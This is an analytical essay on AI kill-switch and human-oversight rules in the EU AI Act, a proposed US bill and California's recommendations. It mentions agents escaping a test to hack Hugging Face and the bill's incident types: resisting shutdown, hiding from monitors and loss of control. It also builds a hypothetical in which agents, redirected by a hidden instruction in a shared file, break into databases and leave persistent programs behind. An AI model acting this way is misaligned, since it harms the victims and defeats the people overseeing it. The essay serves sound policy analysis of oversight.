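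Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system and sells or supplies it under its own name. A company that uses the system in its work is a deployer, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards or specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people.

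The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what these people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
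- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item resembles the emergency stop on a factory machine, including the requirement to halt in a safe state. But Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt. It also doesn't specify how many systems one button must stop, so a company running 500 copies of a program could arguably comply with a separate button for each.

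*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore responsible for whatever the engineers failed to prevent, and Bainbridge thought automation makes people worse at that job.

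These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law adopted that June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, which already has rules on remote supervisors and emergency stops.

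### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick out a face in a crowd and match it to a name. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is human-in-the-loop oversight in the strict sense. For other systems, Article 14 allows the system to act unless someone intervenes.

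A second checker helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm the same false match only 4% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

But both checkers may be looking at the same two photographs and the same confidence score. If the same thing misleads them both, the figure stays close to 20%. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule would probably work better if the second checker couldn't see the score or the first checker's answer.

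The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can be especially harmful in these areas because it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Why this may not work for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 is poorly suited to AI agents. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, so a coding or purchasing agent may fall outside Article 14.

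Where the oversight requirement does apply, the overseer has to monitor agents in real time and override them when necessary. This is hard when many agents work faster than people, start sub-agents, and react to each other. People also have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An overseer might watch each of 50 agents carefully and still miss a problem that arises only from their combined behaviour.

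Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. An agent that picks its own tools and passes work to other companies' agents can violate all three.

They also doubt that kill switches will work well, because someone has to anticipate and specify what triggers them. This is a good objection to an automatic switch with a short list of triggers, but a weaker one to a switch that a person can press for any reason, or to a duty to pause like OpenAI's. Stock-market circuit breakers avoid the problem by responding to a fall in prices, whatever caused it.

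An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that better systems are harder to supervise, because people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice when they fail. The essay's claim that Article 14 does not acknowledge this problem is overstated, since Article 14 names automation bias. But Article 14 only asks providers to help overseers remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not be enough to overcome it.

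### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. MacKenzie wrote in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that the bill came soon after that incident. However, the text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the intrusion is a better explanation for the attention the bill received than for its wording.

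The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has to meet three conditions to be covered:

- It operates such a system, or builds one into a system of its own.
- It makes the technology available to others, for instance through an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

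Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold, so most businesses that merely use AI would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is less clear how the conditions apply to an unreleased model, which brings in no revenue, although the company that owns it would probably be covered because of its other models.

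Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also lists the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. Under the bill itself, the department would have to consider requiring throttling and other gradual measures, such as disabling a single capability and moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

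CISA would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue the binding rules, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before they saw the government's advice on how it should work.

### Who could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

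| Covered incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Unintended conduct by an AI system that kills people or causes economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million |
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down | None |
| A system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

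None of these counts as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption arguably no longer applies once agents have escaped. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that no covered incident had taken place. Congress could close this gap by stating that the exemption ends when a system reaches anything outside the test.

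The company's response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users what to expect, and confirm to the department that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This check is one of the bill's better features because a company can wrongly believe it has shut everything down, as OpenAI did.

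A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would remain in force during that time, so a company that had done nothing wrong might wait a week for a reply. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is a lot of money, but a very large developer might lose more by obeying:

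$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

The fine would be smaller than the lost sales if a shutdown cut off all of a company's AI revenue and that revenue exceeded $7.3 billion a year. Most orders would probably cut off less, and the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

Under a more worrying exception in the bill, a technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form, but read literally, it could also excuse a company that discovered its kill switch was broken only when the government ordered the company to use it. The bill requires companies to maintain the switch but not to test it regularly, though CISA might add that requirement by rule.

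### Rival bills and the delay in Congress

In August, Congressman Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass the AI kill switch bill that year (*AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress soon had several other bills to consider. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed requiring developers to build in an emergency shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and jobs.

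Senators from both parties expected none of these proposals to advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes the Democrat Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The expected inaction was unusual because the heads of several AI companies were calling for the industry to slow down. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially no chance of acting before the November elections. The Senate then blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up his bill, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*.

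The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### California's recommendations

California may act sooner. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The order revived an idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang (2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Jason Goldman, one of four outside experts who advised the agencies, said the order addressed two of the hardest questions: who verifies a company's safety claims, and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts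 to deliver on his AI executive order*).

California published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

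Giving the company the first chance to act is useful because its engineers know the system and can often find a narrower measure than a complete shutdown. But a company that does not know what its agents are doing, like OpenAI in July, cannot refuse to stop them.

Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models. Such a demonstration could reveal a broken switch before an emergency, whereas the federal bill focuses on checks afterwards. Independent auditors would test the models, and the state might assign the auditors rather than let companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they are invited back.

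The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on shutdown authority.

### Which switch each law reaches

An AI agent depends on chips in a data centre, a network, a model and an application that turns the model's output into actions. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to consider all of these levels and choose the least disruptive action that will stop the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, that might mean blocking an internet address or an account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

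The table compares the three laws by level. The typical owners are generalisations, since some AI developers run their own data centres.

| Level | Who usually holds the switch | Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations, as summarised by the governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Cloud company or data-centre owner | Not covered | Indirectly, if the department requires developers to be able to cut a model's computing power | Not mentioned |
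| Networks | Internet and network companies | Not covered | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| Models | The developer, or whoever runs a copy | Only as part of a high-risk system | Covered, for the largest developers | Covered |
| Applications | The company using the agent | Covered, if high-risk | Partly: the developer must be able to suspend an account | Only by shutting down the model |

Outside Article 14, the AI Act also lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. This is a regulator's power over a product, though, and officials would be unlikely to complete the process within an hour.

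The laws also differ in who has to show that a stop works. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the stop function, but nobody has to confirm that a particular stop succeeded. The federal bill requires the company to confirm that the stop succeeded and the government to check. California would require proof in advance that a stop works. Ideally, a law would require both a rehearsal and a check after a real stop.

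### One incident, three companies, two countries

A hypothetical incident in March 2028 shows the gaps these laws would leave. Article 14 will apply to stand-alone systems by then. Suppose that Congress and California have also enacted the American proposals as currently written.

A Californian developer supplies a model online to a German recruitment company. The company has used it to build 500 agents that screen job applications, a high-risk use. A hidden instruction in a shared file makes the agents start breaking into other employers' personnel databases, with each agent making two attempts an hour. The agents also take over several servers that a German cloud company rents to a different customer, and leave simple programs there that keep trying stolen passwords without the model.

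Article 14 would help first, because it requires the recruitment company to give its overseer a way to stop the agents. She could halt them within seconds if she notices the attack and the company has built a single control for all 500. She could not remove the programs on the cloud company's servers, and she may not know they are there. If the agents had been buying office supplies instead of screening applicants, Article 14 might not have required the company to provide the control.

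The AI Kill Switch Act would give the developer a way to suspend the recruitment company's account. This would stop the agents even if the overseer was asleep, without affecting other customers. But the developer would first have to identify the account. The victims could see only that the attacks came from the recruitment company's systems and from rented servers in Germany, and neither would necessarily lead them to the developer.

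The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to act, because a loss of control doesn't have to cause a minimum amount of damage to qualify. The order would not bind the recruitment company if it earned less than $500 million from the technology. It also would not bind a cloud company that only rented out servers. Even shutting down the model completely would leave the password programs running, and it would cut off all the developer's other customers.

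California's power would add little if the developer was willing to cooperate. It would matter if the developer refused to suspend a valuable customer.

In Germany, officials might also have to work out which authority was in charge. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the AI Act may delay intervention by dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. In this case, a German authority would probably supervise the recruitment system, and the AI Office would supervise the model it runs on.

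Reporting deadlines would be far too slow to help with the stop. The federal bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. California's advisers would shorten the state's own deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If nobody stopped the agents, they would make this many attempts in the meantime:

500 agents × 2 attempts × 48 hours = 48,000 attempts

500 agents × 2 attempts × 360 hours = 360,000 attempts

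Reports like these still help regulators and other companies prepare for the next incident. To end this one, the cloud company, the recruitment company and the developer would have to compare information within minutes. Article 14 and the federal bill do not require them to hold each other's emergency contacts, and the governor's summary of California's plan does not mention such a duty.

### Objections to a government kill switch

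An official who can switch off a company's main product could use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. The federal bill limits this power by requiring a covered incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court. But its definition of loss of control is very broad, and AI systems often do things nobody intended, so a hostile official could probably find an example at any large developer.

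The delay in reviewing an order makes this worse. Congress could reduce the risk by making each order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renews it. The government could still act quickly in an emergency, and a company would not have to stay closed while it waited for the department to reconsider its own decision.

A justified government order to stop a model can also do harm, because hospitals, banks and other companies may depend on the model. The federal bill's gradual measures and its requirement that CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules are sensible responses. Moving users to an earlier version would help only if that version lacked the fault and had enough computing power to take over the work at short notice.

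Models with openly published weights pose a more basic problem, because the developer can shut down only its own copies. Anyone who has downloaded the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, can run the model on suitable computers. Under the federal bill, CISA would consider how developers make their weights available when defining which technology is covered, but that definition couldn't give developers control over copies they had already released.

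Lieu answers that closed models, which stay on their developers' computers, were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. A law that covered only those models would have been relevant to the incidents of summer 2026. Such a law will become less useful if freely available models catch up, or if attackers switch to them because nobody can turn them off. Officials would then have to rely on cloud companies and networks, or on chips that need a licence to run, and might have to disrupt many more unrelated users. Banning open models would also take them away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on one to investigate the attack.

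Even a law that covers only closed models depends on the companies that run them. The German broadcaster DW points out that the AI Kill Switch Act would still rely on the cooperation of businesses that want to make a profit. Fines and inspections can make cooperation more likely, but government inspectors cannot quickly find every copy of a model on a company's computers if its own engineers have lost track of them. Companies are already adding terms like these to their contracts with AI suppliers because, according to Bhargava, legislation moves more slowly than the technology. A contract can give a customer the right to have its own agents stopped, but it gives no such right to an outsider whom those agents attack.

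### Alerts between countries

The German cloud company in the example needs to know whom to call in California. Governments have begun to promise better communication about such incidents. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

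In an emergency, the participation of OpenAI and Anthropic matters more than the absence of the American government, because the companies can shut their agents down. A prompt alert could have helped OpenAI find its agents sooner, but the promise sets no deadline, so an alert sent two weeks after an attack would also satisfy it.

To coordinate a stop, the signatories would need to agree on who answers alerts at night, how soon they must reply, and what an alert should contain. An alert with server addresses, account names and attack times would let a developer search its own records before the victim finishes investigating. The signatories could test this with a drill in which a company in one country reports an unidentified agent and a developer in another has to find and stop it.
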